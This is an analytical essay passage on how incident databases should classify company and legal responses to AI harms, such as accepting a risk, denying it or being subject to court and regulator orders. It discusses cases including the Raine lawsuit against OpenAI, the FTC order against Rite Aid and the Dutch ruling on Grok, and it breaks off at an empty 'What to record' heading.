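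The example's realism depends mainly on the 10 per cent figure. Xiao and colleagues found compensation in about 6 per cent of the incidents they coded, which makes a low share plausible, but they counted incidents, not money. The firm may have other reasons to act, such as fear of losing customers or being blamed, and these would raise its effective share. The figures also leave out the system's benefits, so they show that the control is worth buying but not that the firm should switch the system off.

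Totals can also hide an unfair distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death with exposing each of 100 people to a 1 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimising expected deaths would mean choosing the first. Many people would find that unfair to the one person. In the invented example, the remaining $5 million might likewise fall on thousands of people or on a handful, and the table would look the same either way.

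### Rules that look beyond the firm

Under NIST's MANAGE 1.4, organisations should document the remaining risk to those who buy an AI system ("downstream acquirers") and those who use it. The playbook suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated, and setting up procedures for disclosing them to the relevant buyers and users, together with known limitations and proposed warning labels.

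In the example, this would make some of the $9 million visible to people outside the firm. A buyer who learns of a limitation can refuse the system, ask for a lower price or add a safeguard. But the firm could disclose everything and still reject the control. MANAGE 1.4 also leaves out people who neither buy nor use the system. With a driverless taxi, for example, the disclosure might reach the taxi company and its passengers but not pedestrians. Other parts of NIST's framework do cover effects on communities and society, which would include pedestrians.

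Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding. It requires providers (roughly, the developers) of high-risk AI systems to continuously manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act treats uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, but a shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds would probably not qualify.

The article requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore can't just warn deployers about a fault it could have designed out. These duties cover only risks the provider can reasonably address through development, design or technical information.

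After these measures, both the risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The passive wording does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may later disagree. Unlike ISO's definition of risk, the article directs the provider to consider other people's health, safety and rights. In the invented example, the provider would have to start from the $10 million of harm, assuming it was harm of these kinds, rather than the $1 million it pays.

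In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that the proposed Act's requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" would be unworkable if authorities read it narrowly. They preferred a reasonableness test that takes costs and benefits into account, as in negligence law. NIST lists their 2021 paper, *Where Residual Risks Reside*, among the references for its guidance on responding to risks.

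If the control in the example cost $50 million instead of $2 million, a strict duty could oblige the provider to spend that much to prevent $5 million of harm. A reasonableness test that counted harm to outsiders would excuse the provider at $50 million but not at $2 million. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also recognised that deciding how much risk is acceptable involves a choice of values. They wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the decision, and affected people to have a meaningful say. The final text refers to technical feasibility, so the disagreement about cost remains relevant.

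*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) relays a different criticism, that the Act may settle the balance between competing rights and interests in advance because it classifies systems by intended use. This would leave little room to adjust when circumstances change. The paper proposes instead to assess scenarios by looking at how hazards, exposure, vulnerability and existing safeguards combine. This approach suits incident records because an incident is a scenario that has happened.

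Technical standards are supposed to give providers a practical way to comply with the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by Soler Garrido and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why existing international standards on risk management are not enough. Those standards focus on an organisation and its objectives, whereas the Act focuses on the risks that a product poses to individuals. A firm could follow ISO 31000 and accept the risk in the invented example without making the judgement Article 9 requires, which is whether the remaining risk to those individuals is acceptable.

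When the Act was adopted in 2024, Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 9 applied to a company's response therefore depends on which date was in force for that system when the incident occurred.

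A format already exists for recording accepted risks without hiding who bears them. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) sets out how a developer could argue that its system is ethically acceptable, using a robotaxi service as the example. The developer identifies each group that bears a risk and records what remains for that group in a "residual risk matrix", then uses the matrix in a separate argument about justice. How to fill in the matrix is less clear for psychological harm, loss of privacy or discrimination, because researchers have not settled how to measure these harms or how much of each is tolerable.

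An incident report could use the rows of this matrix without the measurements. For a robotaxi, the rows might be passengers, pedestrians, other drivers and road workers. For each group, a coder could record whether, according to the source, anyone told them about the remaining risk and whether they agreed to it. Many entries would be "unknown", but the report would no longer treat the company's acceptance of the risk as acceptance by these groups.

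## Denial: is it a risk treatment at all?

Suppose the retailer tells a newspaper that its chatbot never misled anyone. The statement is a response to the incident, but the chatbot will give the next customer the same answers. An incident database still needs a category for it, because companies respond with statements more often than with anything else. In many incidents, according to Xiao and colleagues, a statement was the only public response.

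### Five things a company can deny

A company accused over an AI incident can deny that the event happened, that it caused harm, that the AI system played a part, that the company was responsible, or that it broke the law.

The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* denied the event when it passed on its supplier's assurance that humans had written the disputed articles.

Moodbeam, a start-up, came close to denying the harm. When critics accused it of monitoring employees' emotions, it defended its product as a way to support people working from home. Xiao and colleagues say this played down the privacy concerns.

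In a lawsuit over care that it refused to pay for, the American health insurer UnitedHealth maintains that its AI tool, nH Predict, served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

An algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer pointed to its customers' responsibility. Richards and colleagues quote a spokesperson who said customers could tailor the model "to their specific practice".

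OpenAI has denied breaching the law in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman who is suing the company alleges that its chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A woman whose husband died in the attack replied that free speech can't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

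These denials differ in how much the company concedes. The sepsis developer did not dispute in its reply that the algorithm had made errors, and an argument that OpenAI had no duty to warn could succeed even if ChatGPT did everything the claimant alleges. The word "denied" alone doesn't capture this difference, so a record should also list what the company denied, which may be several things in one statement.

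Some responses resemble denials but aren't. A company that declines to comment or says it is still investigating has not rejected any claim. Popchanovska and colleagues include refusals to remove content in their category of Avoidance and Denial, but a company can refuse to remove a video while agreeing that it exists and upsets people. It makes sense to record that response as a refusal to act rather than a denial.

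### True denials

Some denials are true. If a customer complains that a retailer's chatbot promised her a refund, but she had been using a fake website, the retailer's denial is correct. A database that labels every denial as evasion would be unfair to the retailer and would send anyone studying chatbot errors to the wrong system.

A true denial can change the rest of the record, depending on what the company denied. If the retailer's chatbot never gave the answer, the report should no longer list the chatbot as the system involved. If an employee gave the wrong answer, the customer's loss is real but AI did not cause it. If the court finds only that the retailer broke no law, the record of the incident stays the same, since a chatbot can mislead people without the retailer breaking the law.

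Databases can include an incident while the parties still disagree about it. Richards and colleagues quote the AI Incident Database's definition, which covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor has an entry on a lawsuit over the death of a teenager named Adam Raine, which notes that OpenAI denies causing the death but still classes the case as an incident because someone suffered real harm that an AI system allegedly caused (OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025)).

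That is reasonable while the question is open. But the same reasoning would justify keeping the case in the database even if OpenAI later proved to be right, because someone would still have died and the allegation would still have been made. The record therefore needs a place to note whether a denial was later confirmed or refuted, so that readers can distinguish a company that cleared its name from one that did not.

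### Denial against the four classes

The retailer denies that its chatbot makes mistakes and keeps using it for 50,000 conversations a year. The denial is not avoidance, because the activity has not stopped. It is not mitigation, because about 50 customers a year still lose £200 each. It is not transfer, because no insurer or other party has agreed to take over any of the cost.

Of the four treatments, acceptance is the closest to denial, since a company that accepts a risk may also leave its system unchanged. But acceptance requires someone with authority to acknowledge the risk and decide to keep it, whereas a denial rejects the claim that there is a risk to decide about. The same company can do both. At a retailer, for example, the head of customer service might sign a note in March accepting the chatbot's error rate, and the press office might tell a reporter in June that the chatbot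 is reliable. The June statement isn't evidence of the March decision, and it gives the retailer a reason to keep the note private.

A company may also believe its own denial. Security trainers call this rejecting the risk. In the official study guide for the CISSP, a certification for security professionals, Chapple, Stewart and Gibson (2021) list rejecting or ignoring a risk after the legitimate responses and call it unacceptable. In their view, an organisation that denies a risk exists and hopes for the best has not taken the care a prudent one would.

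The trainers' warning is about what an organisation believes and does internally, so it does not apply to every public denial. A company that has studied a complaint carefully and found no fault has assessed the risk rather than rejected it. Another company may deny a fault in public while quietly repairing it. Outsiders cannot call either response risk rejection without knowing what the company investigated, and press statements seldom include that information.

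### Whose risk does a denial reduce?

The best argument for counting denial as a treatment starts from ISO's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. One of the retailer's objectives is presumably to avoid paying claims. Popchanovska and colleagues similarly describe denial as a way of managing risk by limiting liability.

Suppose all 50 misled customers ask for their £200 back. If the retailer admits the errors, it pays every claim. If it denies the errors, 30 customers give up and the other 20 persist until they are repaid.

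| Per year | Retailer admits the errors | Retailer denies the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misled | 50 | 50 |
| Refunds the retailer pays | £10,000 | £4,000 |
| Loss left with customers | £0 | £6,000 |
| Total loss | £10,000 | £10,000 |

The denial reduces the retailer's loss by 60 per cent without preventing any errors. It would count as mitigation in the retailer's risk register, under a heading such as "claims from customers", because it makes a payment less likely. Calling it mitigation would be badly misleading in an incident report about misled customers.

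Denial is even more valuable in court. California's Code of Civil Procedure treats a material allegation as true for the purposes of a case unless the defendant's answer disputes it. A defendant that wants to contest a claim must therefore deny something, whatever it thinks of the evidence. A denial in a court filing is usually weaker evidence of what a company believes than one it volunteers to a newspaper, so the record should state where the company made the denial.

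Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described this kind of self-protection in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). He distinguished the risks an organisation is supposed to manage from secondary risks to its own reputation. As outsiders demand more accountability, organisations and experts put more effort into managing the secondary risks. They add disclaimers and keep records that will look defensible if something goes wrong, and professionals become less willing to use their own judgement.

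*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) similarly distinguishes societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, such as blame for a failure, which threaten the bodies that regulate those dangers. The theory is about regulators, but the distinction applies fairly easily to companies. Misled customers face a small-scale societal risk, and the retailer faces an institutional risk of blame and claims.

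On this account, denial is a treatment of the company's risk of being blamed. The company both owns and bears that risk, so the usual assumption behind the four classes holds. The public faces a different risk, which the denial appears to leave unchanged.

"Untouched" is only roughly right, because a denial can affect the public indirectly. If the retailer delays its filter by six months to avoid appearing to admit a fault, the chatbot will mislead about 12 more customers, who will lose roughly £2,500. To remove this incentive to delay, American courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, although California allows such evidence in some product liability cases.

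A true denial can also help the public. When a company shows that its customers were using a fake website, it gives them a reason to check the address before they type in their details. A false denial may instead persuade people to keep trusting a faulty system.

Denial does not always protect the company either. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that it made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Those claims were mostly general assurances rather than replies to a particular incident, but a denial is also an assurance, and claimants can add it to their case if evidence later contradicts it.

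### Denial as crisis communication

Public relations researchers have long included denial in their classifications, because they study how organisations protect their reputations. In *Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (1995), William Benoit divided "image repair" into five broad strategies. An organisation can deny the accusation, evade responsibility, make the act seem less offensive, correct the problem, or admit fault and ask for forgiveness. Benoit counted shifting the blame as a form of denial.

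Timothy Coombs (2007), in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis*, grouped the main responses to a crisis as deny, diminish and rebuild. A company that diminishes a crisis makes excuses or plays down the damage, and one that rebuilds apologises or offers compensation. The choice depends on how responsible the public is likely to hold the company. Coombs recommends denial mainly for rumours and for challenges to a company's conduct, and rebuilding for crises the company could have prevented.

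The table matches the five points of denial to these two schemes. The last column lists evidence that could show whether the denial is true.

| What the company denies | Benoit | Coombs | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | Simple denial | Deny | Logs, recordings, witnesses |
| The harm | Simple denial, or minimising if it concedes some harm | Deny or diminish | Records and accounts from the people affected |
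| The AI system's part | Simple denial | Deny | System logs, and a comparison with what would have happened without the system |
| Its own responsibility | Shifting the blame | Deny, by finding a scapegoat | Contracts, instructions and design documents |
| A breach of the law | No exact match; evading responsibility if it pleads ignorance | No exact match; diminish if it pleads ignorance | A court's ruling |

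Both schemes place denial beside apology, compensation and repair, since any of them may protect a reputation. The response field in an incident report can also list denial alongside these without implying that it treats the risk. Practitioners also use this vocabulary for AI. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* names denying, apologising and making an excuse as three of the main strategies.

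Prahl and Goh (2021), in *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, applied the existing frameworks to 23 AI failures. They reviewed what each company said and how the media then covered the failure, to see which strategies drew positive or negative reactions. Several established strategies could be effective, while others tended to be unsuccessful. They also found signs of a newer strategy, in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system.

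AI incidents often involve such uncertainty. The hospital can say it relied on figures from the sepsis model's developer, and the developer can say the hospital should have adjusted the model. Each may be partly right, and a patient who reads both statements still won't know whom to hold responsible.

The sample is small, and the companies chose their own strategies. A company with a minor failure may find it easier to apologise and may also get milder coverage, so milder coverage alone does not show that the apology worked. Prahl and Goh also use "mitigation" to mean reducing the company's crisis. By that measure, a denial could succeed even if the AI system kept making the same errors.

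A company may sometimes do better to admit that AI was involved. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) used laboratory experiments to test the hypothesis that consumers react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm made the harmful error than when a person did. If they do, "the algorithm did it" becomes a useful excuse. That excuse admits the AI system's part but plays down the responsibility of the people who chose to use it, so a field that recorded only whether the company denied AI involvement would miss it.

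The credibility of a denial probably matters as well. Richards and colleagues identified five official responses, all to incidents that the companies could hardly deny. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, had posted its racist messages in public. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with companies acknowledging failures mainly when a denial would not be believed.

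### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that chat logs in the lawsuit showed the model had discouraged him from seeking mental health help.

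OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. It called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). TechSpot describes the company's further argument that Adam had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service. Even if each of the facts that OpenAI cites is correct, something important remains open:

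| OpenAI's argument | What it denies | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times | The AI system's part | Its other replies did harm |
| Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT | The AI system's part | ChatGPT made an existing danger worse |
| Adam broke the terms, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide | OpenAI's responsibility | OpenAI could have foreseen such use and designed for it |

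OpenAI wrote that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", misuse had caused or contributed to the harm. Defendants often argue in the alternative like this, so that they still have a defence if the court rejects their main one. A coder should record both denials and should not read the one about misuse as an admission that ChatGPT played a part.

OpenAI also cited a provision in its terms under which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output in certain ways. If a court enforces it, the terms will have transferred some of the cost to the user. OpenAI's answer relies on that earlier transfer and does not create a new one. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by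 Suicide* (2025)).

At first, outsiders could do little to check OpenAI's reading of the chats, because the company had submitted the transcripts under seal, which keeps them out of the public record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it made public, and that the family's complaint had quoted selected portions that needed more context. In a 17 December update, it said that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. Sealing can protect a grieving family's privacy, but it can also leave everyone else dependent on the two sides' summaries.

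While OpenAI was denying that ChatGPT caused the death, it was also changing the product. After the lawsuit, it announced parental controls, which it introduced in September 2025, two months before its answer to the suit. They let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress. In February 2026, OpenAI promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* that adult users would be able to name a trusted person to receive notifications.

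A form that allows only one response would omit either the controls or the dispute about the cause. A company can add a safeguard without believing that its absence caused a death, and it can deny causing one teenager's death without ruling out a danger to others. The record should have separate dated entries for the parental controls in September 2025, the denial in November 2025, and the promise of a new feature in February 2026.

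The litigation has not settled the question of cause. California's courts combined Adam's case, *Raine*, with others about ChatGPT in a single proceeding (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The court found that the cases shared questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. That is a reason to manage them together, not a finding for either side. In July 2026 there were about two dozen such lawsuits, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead for the claimants (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

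A growing number of claims is weak evidence against OpenAI's denial in this case. It could mean that ChatGPT has harmed many people, or that publicity about the first lawsuits prompted others to sue. A settlement would not show that the denial was false, because companies sometimes pay to end a case they might have won. Until a court examines the cause of Adam's death, the most accurate entry is that OpenAI denies causing it and his family disputes this.

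### Tesla's logs and Palantir's statement

A company can support a denial with data, as Tesla did when it released a crashed car's logs to suggest driver error. Such data is better evidence than a bare statement because a log can show whether the driving system was on, how fast the car was travelling and whether the driver braked.

It is much harder to learn from a log why the driver trusted the system. If the car's design or marketing had led the driver to expect too much of it, driver error and poor design could both have contributed to the crash. Evidence that the driver made a mistake therefore doesn't prove that the system played no part. The carmaker also holds the data and can decide which parts to release. A coder should therefore note who released a log, whether anyone independent has seen all of it, and which of these two claims it supports.

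The same question arises often. Richards and colleagues found 174 incidents in which a large technology company both developed and deployed a system that harmed its users, and 41 of them were Tesla crashes.

Palantir, an American software company, has made a more cautious denial about a much deadlier event. Its AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike targets in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

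These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because software can work as its developer intended and still contribute to a disaster if the military gives it outdated information and trusts the result. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not yet check either account.

"There is no evidence of fault" is also a weaker claim than "there was no fault". It describes what investigators had found or made public by a certain date, so it could be true in September but false by December. A coder should keep Palantir's wording and date, because "Palantir denies fault" would attribute a stronger claim to the company than it made.

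## Legal enforcement: responses by someone other than the risk owner

Avoid, transfer, mitigate and accept are choices made by a risk owner. If a regulator bans the retailer's chatbot, or a misled customer takes the retailer to court, someone other than the retailer has chosen the response. Legal enforcement covers any action by a court, regulator, prosecutor or claimant that compels or punishes someone, or seeks to. It often appears in reports of AI incidents, and it can lead to a withdrawal, a repair, a payment or no change.

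### Seven stages under one label

Incident data often merge the stages of a legal case. For example, Popchanovska and colleagues use a subcategory for courts and law enforcement that also includes cease-and-desist letters. A lawyer's letter asking the retailer to switch off its chatbot would get the same label as a judge's order to do so, although only the order is binding.

| Stage | What has happened | Must anyone change the system? | Do the people harmed get money? |
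|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Someone has made an accusation | No | No |
| Investigation | An authority is looking into it | No | No |
| Filed suit | Someone has asked a court to act | No | No |
| Order | A court or regulator has imposed duties | If the order requires it | If the order awards damages |
| Settlement | The parties have agreed terms | If the terms require it | Often |
| Penalty | Someone has to pay a fine or serve a sentence | No, unless an order comes with it | Usually not |
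| New law | A legislature has changed the rules | If the law covers the system | Rarely |

The suit that eight US states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 belongs in the third row. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). A coder who entered those safeguards as mitigation would be recording something the states have only requested. A settlement can include both money and changes to a product. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes one from August 2026, in which Meta agreed with 48 states on payments and on design changes to Facebook and Instagram.

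The stages don't always come in this order. A family sued Character.AI for wrongful death in 2024, before several states began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

A later decision can also reverse an earlier one. A Minnesota law lets the state fine technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. Grok's developer, xAI, challenged the law, and on 4 September 2026 a federal judge declined to put it on hold while the case continued (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). A month later, a news aggregator reported that xAI had blocked enforcement (gen-ai.news, *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps*, 2026). An aggregator is a weak source for a court decision,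 but its report is enough reason not to assume that the September ruling still stands, and a record should therefore date each stage separately.

### The order against Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in its stores. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint in federal court (FTC, 2023). The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them had followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. It also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy before or after deploying it.

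Rite Aid disagreed with some of the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Retail Dive. The FTC said the system was in hundreds of stores. The two sides had already agreed to a settlement, which the FTC filed with its complaint, and Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The final version, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, dates from 5 March 2024. The table sorts its main clauses by what they compel.

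| Clause | What Rite Aid has to do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not use facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years | Compelled avoidance |
| II | Delete the customer images it collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and instruct third parties that received them to do the same | Compelled removal of a risk source |
| III | Before using any permitted biometric surveillance, assess the risks to customers, test accuracy and train staff, then repeat this every year | Compelled mitigation |
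| III.G | Not use such a system without sound scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate, or if serious risks to customers remain | Avoidance, if the condition applies |
| IV–VI | Notify customers, investigate and answer their complaints, and limit how long it keeps biometric data | Compelled mitigation |
| VII–VIII | Run a security programme for customers' data and not misrepresent how it protects them | Mitigation of a different risk |
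| IX–XVI | Obtain outside assessments of data security, certify compliance every year, keep records and answer the FTC's questions | Evidence of compliance |

The new order includes data security clauses because the FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order on protecting customers' information. Rite Aid consented to the new order, which replaced the earlier one (FTC (2024)). The data security clauses have little to do with false matches, so counting every clause as a response to the facial recognition incident would overstate that response.

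The order imposes no fine, yet Xiao and colleagues file it under "repercussions", which they define as punitive consequences. A five-year ban can hurt a company, but a reader of their data could easily assume that Rite Aid had paid a penalty. The order also gives no compensation or other remedy to customers whom staff had wrongly accused, and its complaints procedure covers systems the company might use later.

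The ban also came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology, so it prevented the company from resuming use before 2029 rather than ending existing use. This still counts as avoidance, which includes not starting an activity. However, an incident record should list Rite Aid as the actor for the withdrawal in 2020 and the FTC as the actor for the ban in 2024.

Making a voluntary withdrawal compulsory matters most when a company changes hands. The Rite Aid order binds the company's successors. Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers were largely its own decision, and the company has since gone bankrupt. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions were not compulsory and a buyer could reverse them. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*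 (2026), 42 attorneys general had opposed the planned sale by late November, and the sale included private chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

The clauses in the last row of the table produce evidence about whether Rite Aid obeys the other clauses, and they fit none of the usual headings of avoidance, mitigation, compensation and punishment. The independent assessor examines only the data security programme. For biometric surveillance, Rite Aid's own staff do the testing, its board receives the results, a senior manager certifies compliance, and the FTC can demand the records.

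### The Dutch ruling on Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online abuse, was not satisfied with the restrictions X placed on Grok in January 2026, and in February it sued X and xAI in Amsterdam. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) summarises the ruling of 26 March. The companies argued that they had added safeguards, including filters that rejected certain requests, but the court said they had not shown that these were effective. Shortly before the hearing, Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of an undressed person, according to *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

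| What the court ordered | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| Grok must not undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, or produce child sexual abuse material there | Compelled mitigation |
| X must not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make such images | Avoidance, if the condition applies |
| The companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied | Evidence of compliance |
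| €100,000 for each day of disobedience | Pressure to comply |

The first measure in the ruling is mitigation, like X's own filter in January, because xAI can continue to offer photo editing if Grok stops undressing people. Rite Aid, by contrast, couldn't use facial recognition in its shops during the five years even if the technology became perfectly accurate. News reports called the xAI ruling a ban, but classifying both cases as bans would hide whether a company has to give up a technology or fix it.

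The companies owe the daily payment only if they disobey, so it doesn't punish them for images that Grok had already produced. A database that recorded "fined €100,000 a day" would wrongly show a threatened penalty as one already incurred. Golunova's summary mentions no compensation for the people in the earlier images.

The court's summary of the ruling limits the ban to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to making and distributing images there (Amsterdam District Court, *Vonnis in kort geding*, 2026). Offlimits (2026) argues that the effect is worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. That may be right in practice, but it is the winning side's interpretation. The ruling is also an interim judgment, so later proceedings could change it (Amsterdam District Court, *Interim Judgement*, 2026).

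### The regulator as risk owner

A defender of the four classes can answer that these cases do fit once we identify the right risk owner. A regulator is accountable for certain risks to the public and has authority to manage them, as a risk owner does, so enforcement could be the regulator's own risk treatment. In *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, Klasfeld (2026) reports that the judge who declined to suspend the Minnesota law described it as "aimed at protecting the public".

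On this view, the FTC was mitigating the risk that shoppers face from facial recognition, because it made one chain stop using the technology while other shops could continue. California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips would also be mitigation for the state, which is responsible for all its roads, and avoidance for Waymo.

Enforcement may also reduce risk through deterrence, if other companies take more care for fear of the same treatment. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the Rite Aid order made clear that the agency would be vigilant about biometric surveillance, which shows that the agency wanted other companies to notice. Evidence that deterrence worked would have to show how many other retailers dropped or improved their systems because of the order, rather than because of bad publicity or cost.

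Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. The hypothetical firm in the section on acceptance would lose $1.5 million a year by buying a control that prevents $5 million of harm. If a regulator has a 10 per cent chance each year of catching and fining a firm without the control, the fine has to exceed $15 million before a firm that looks only at its expected costs will buy it. If the chance is 2 per cent, the fine has to exceed $75 million. The incident record would show a smaller fine as enforcement, but the fine would not change the firm's decision.

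People punish wrongdoers partly because they think the wrongdoers deserve it, so a fine can have a purpose even if it deters nobody. Xiao and colleagues mention a Massachusetts man arrested for cyberstalking after he used AI tools to make fake nude images of a victim. Prosecutors might think he deserved punishment even if they expected it to have no effect on anyone else. Calling his prosecution "mitigation" would imply that they expected it to reduce risk, which they may not have.

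Private lawsuits are a harder case for the defender. A customer who sues the retailer for £200 bears the risk but has no authority over the chatbot and no duty to protect other customers. She can take the money even if the chatbot stays the same. Treating the court as the risk owner doesn't fit well either, because a civil court generally has to wait for someone to bring a case, then decides what the parties have asked it to decide, and does not monitor the retailer's error rate.

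Offlimits falls between a victim and a regulator. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that it went to court after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits asked for a ban, and the court accepted that it could sue to protect other people's interests. It aimed to reduce a public risk but had no power to order any change itself, so it met only part of ISO's definition of a risk owner.

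Legal actions that fail in court are the hardest to classify. If a judge dismisses a suit against the retailer, the chatbot is no safer than before. The legal bills might make the retailer more careful, or other companies might conclude from its victory that they can safely do the same. The retailer may also have won because the accusation was false, in which case there was no fault to correct. A coder who entered "mitigate" when the suit was filed would then have difficulty identifying a risk that it reduced.

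Changing the owner therefore works reasonably well for orders by authorities with a duty to protect the public, but only if the record names the owner. Otherwise, one coder will enter the Rite Aid ban as "avoid" and another as "mitigate", both with good reason.

### Enforcement as the company's own risk

From inside a company, enforcement is something to guard against. ISO has separate guidance on this, ISO 31022 (2020), which applies the approach of ISO 31000 to legal risk. Legal risk includes risk from laws, regulations and contracts, and from duties that exist without a contract, such as the duty not to injure a stranger through carelessness. A fine or a lawsuit is then a possible event with a likelihood and a cost, and all four treatments are available:

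| The retailer's response to the risk of claims and fines | Class, for its legal risk | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the chatbot from a country with strict rules | Avoid | The chatbot no longer misleads anyone there |
| Insure against claims | Transfer | No fewer errors |
| Reduce the chatbot's error rate | Mitigate | Fewer misled customers |
| Challenge the rules in court | Mitigate | None, or less protection if it wins |
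| Set money aside for claims and fines | Accept | No fewer errors |

The third and fourth rows have the same class, although only one of them helps customers. Popchanovska and colleagues take the same two points of view without separating them. They describe regulatory fines and victim compensation as financial losses when discussing how incidents affect companies, and as ways of mitigating AI incidents in their taxonomy. Both descriptions are defensible, but they concern different people's risks.

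A company can even treat a court's penalty as a business cost. Golunova reports that the Amsterdam penalty is capped at €10 million, which the companies would reach after 100 days of disobeying the order. A hypothetical feature that earned €150,000 a day would bring in €15 million in that time, so a company that cared only about money would keep it running. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports instead that the daily penalty and the cap apply to each of three companies. The maximum would then be €30 million, and the same feature would take 200 days to earn that much. A company that openly defied a court would probably also face further orders and lose customers. Still, the cap partly determines how much pressure the order exerts, and a record that gives only the daily amount omits it.

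### What to record

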